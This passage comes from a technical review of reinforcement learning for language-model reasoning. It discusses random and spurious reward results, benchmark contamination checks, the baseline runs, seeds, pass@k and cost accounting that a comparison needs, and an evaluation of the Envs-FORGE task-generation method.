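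The effect depended heavily on the model. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards and rewards for wrong answers. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, while correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

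Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, although it could not run the code, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. Training with any of the weak or random rewards raised the share to about 90% or more. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score to 64.4% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

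"Spurious Rewards" attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO's cap on changes in probability. Random rewards push the probability of each word up as often as down. The cap blocks upward pushes once the probability has risen by 20%, and downward pushes once it has fallen by 20%. A word with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so the cap only blocks its downward pushes. On balance, this strengthens the model's already strong habits. Without the cap, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs improved by chance.

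### Contamination and low starting scores

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often the model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
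| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each question, compared with 2% on the newer LiveMathBench. This gap is strong evidence of contamination in the older tests. Any developer with access to a model can repeat the check in an afternoon.

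To test the effect on training, the team generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which could not have appeared in Qwen's training data. Each set had 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. The answers have many decimal places, so the reward rose from 0 to 1 as the model's answer got closer to the correct one. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best score among 16 attempts by the model before reinforcement learning. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

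Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. The memorisation test supports this better than the training experiment does, because the long arithmetic used in training differs from competition problems in other ways besides being new. It gives less scope for useful habits such as writing code, and its reward was graded instead of 0 or 1.

Their paper also found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's message, sharply lowered the base models' MATH-500 scores before training. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the work on training with one example, also reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases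 or in standardised tests. Several trained models scored below the properly measured starting model.

### Later replies

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't easily explain. They argue that the cap makes the model's output less varied but provides no useful signal on its own, and that random rewards do less harm to an accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

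*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also studies memorisation and identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. The researchers took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training had begun on a more task-focused mixture. Each checkpoint produced a set of attempts at generated arithmetic problems. The researchers gave every attempt a random reward, then trained both checkpoints on the same attempts and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and set of attempts.

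| Attempts came from | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The problems were newly generated, so leaked test questions can't explain the gains. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain all of the gains either, because both versions learned from the same lucky wrong answers and the later one still gained more. What the model had learned before reinforcement learning clearly mattered.

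The second row also shows why a single run can mislead. One of the 16 runs gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Running the experiment once would most likely have shown almost no gain, and reporting only the best run would have greatly overstated the effect. Picking the best run by its test score also uses correct answers, which the experiment was meant to exclude. The average gain of 13.7 points in the last row is better evidence that random rewards can work on fresh problems.

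Contamination accounts for part of the gain on older tests, and the model's existing habits and the format of answers account for more. Whichever explanation is right, a gain is evidence that the synthetic tasks helped only to the extent that it exceeds what the same model gains from uninformative rewards.

### Designing the training comparison

A full comparison needs several runs that start from the same model.

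| Run | What comparing it with the main run shows |
|---|---|
| Filtered synthetic tasks (the main run) | |
| Unfiltered synthetic tasks | The value of the filters |
| The same number of real tasks | Whether synthetic tasks are as good |
| Filtered tasks, reward only for the answer format | The part of the gain that is presentation |
| Filtered tasks, random reward | The part that needs no correct answers |

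All five runs should use the same response limit and the same number of steps, prompts per step and rollouts per prompt. A method that discards silent groups can't match the others on both steps and rollouts, so its results belong on two graphs, one against steps and one against rollouts. If real tasks are unavailable, the generator's seed material is usually the best substitute.

A format-only run takes few resources and often settles whether a gain comes from better-formatted output. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* trains a model to predict what an environment will do next. The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ALFWorld, a household simulation, from 13.0 to 32.6. Rewarding only well-formed output, with the same data and budget, raised it to 15.1. Format therefore explains very little of the gain here, unlike in the experiments on one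 training problem.

If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a real advantage of 2 points would often go undetected. With eight runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.0. If eight full runs take too much compute, evaluators can use a smaller model to estimate how much results vary.

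The runs must also be long enough to show late failures. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, rewards based on majority votes or on the model's own confidence failed during prolonged training. In Zhu and Kang's runs with half the labels wrong, AIME scores showed signs of collapse only after 400 steps, so a comparison that ended at step 300 could have missed this.

New tasks from the same generator show only whether the model memorised its training tasks, so whole families of tasks should be kept out of training, such as every route puzzle or every task in one app. At least one outside test should be newer than both the trained model and the model that wrote the tasks, since the latter may have memorised benchmark questions and reproduced them.

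A text search can catch direct copies. Reflection AI splits each task into overlapping runs of seven characters and divides the number of runs two tasks share by the number that occur in either. It treats a training task as a copy of a test question if the result is at least 0.80. A 200-character question has 194 such runs. Changing one digit replaces seven of them, which gives 187/201, or 0.93, so the check catches the copy. Changing four well-separated digits gives 166/222, or 0.75, so the check misses it. Reflection AI acknowledges that the check usually misses paraphrases and translations too, so it can't replace a newer test.

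**One attempt and many.** Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, while pass@k shows how many problems are within the model's reach when it has $k$ attempts. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a problem are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 16, pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 77%.

Pass@1 and pass@16 can move in opposite directions. If a model initially solves each of ten test problems in 30% of attempts, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If, after training, it always solves five of the problems and never solves the other five, its pass@1 rises to 50% and its pass@16 falls to 50%.

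Wu, Zhang and colleagues treat the starting model's pass@16 as a rough ceiling on what better use of its existing abilities could achieve. If the trained model's single-attempt accuracy exceeds this ceiling, training has probably done more than make the model more reliable. But pass@$k$ is misleading for multiple-choice questions when $k$ is large, because 16 random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time.

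### Counting the full cost

Suppose a developer generates 20,000 candidate tasks and samples 32 attempts at each to measure its pass rate. They then keep 5,000 tasks and train on them for four passes with 8 rollouts per task.

| Stage | Calculation | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 20,000 × 32 | 640,000 |
| Training | 5,000 × 8 × 4 | 160,000 |
| Total | | 800,000 |

A paper that reported only the training would leave out 80% of the rollouts. With the same 800,000 rollouts, the developer could have skipped screening and trained on all 20,000 candidates for five passes. The evaluation therefore needs two unfiltered baselines. A run with 160,000 rollouts tests whether the filtered tasks are better, and a run with 800,000 tests whether screening was worth the rollouts it used.

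Screening tasks in two rounds takes fewer rollouts than screening them in one. Eight attempts at every task take 160,000 rollouts. If half of the tasks then show both successes and failures, 24 more attempts at each of those add 240,000, for a total of 400,000. However, eight attempts are too few to identify many hard but solvable tasks. The developer can also reuse the screening results in several training runs, but the measured pass rates become less accurate for each new model.

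Besides rollouts, the pipeline uses judge calls, human checking and tokens to write the tasks. Nine judge calls per candidate, as in Reflection AI's software review, would add 180,000 calls here. Rollouts also differ in length, so tokens or GPU-hours are a fairer unit than the number of rollouts when one method leads to longer attempts.

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100 command-line tasks and estimates how often the current model solves each one. It then chooses whether to make the task harder, easier or merely different, aiming for a pass rate of 0.5. For example, a task with a pass rate of 0.9 gets a harder version with a predicted rate of 0.65, though the size of that drop is a fixed assumption. A model rewrites the whole environment, and the system accepts the new version only if the reference solution earns the reward.

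The comparison uses three standard prompting recipes that treat every starting task alike. Each method ran until it had 100 accepted environments, which were then used to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two columns show results on command-line benchmarks, where the model scored 40.0% and 23.0% before this training.

| Method | Attempts per accepted environment | Tokens per accepted environment | tb-core | tb-2.0 |
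|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot: imitate examples | 2.26 | 24,431 | 43.2% | 24.1% |
| Self-Instruct: invent a related task | 1.90 | 22,723 | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Evol-Instruct: deepen or broaden the task | 2.07 | 25,177 | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| Envs-FORGE | 2.91 | 28,811 | 49.2% | 29.4% |

Fixing the number of accepted environments makes the scores comparable, and counting failed attempts shows that Envs-FORGE had the lowest yield. Its token count needs checking because the listed prompt and completion tokens add up to 2.48 million, while the stated total is 2.88 million.

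The token count covers only writing the environments, not the attempts needed to estimate the starting pass rates. The fixed recipes don't require these attempts. Eight attempts at each of the 100 starting tasks would add 800 agent runs of up to 50 steps each, which could easily use more tokens than writing the environments did. The experiments also don't include a run trained on the 100 original tasks, so the results can't show whether rewriting them helped.

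Envs-FORGE beats the best competing recipe by 2.4 points on the first benchmark and 2.1 on the second, but each method has a single score, with no reported spread between seeds. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, Envs-FORGE scored 77.1% and the best competing recipe 75.8%, each with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The consistent lead is encouraging, but repeated runs are needed to confirm it.

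### What a credible report must state

- The number of candidates, the number left after each filter, and what each filter removes.
- The size of the hand-checked sample, with the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.
- The model and settings behind every pass rate, and a starting score measured with the prompt format that suits the model best.
- The result of every seed, and the rule for choosing the checkpoint.
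- Scores for real-data, unfiltered and format-only runs with the same number of training rollouts.
- Pass@1 and pass@k on held-out families of tasks and on a test newer than both the trained model and the generator.
- The total rollouts, tokens and hours of human work, including those spent on discarded tasks.
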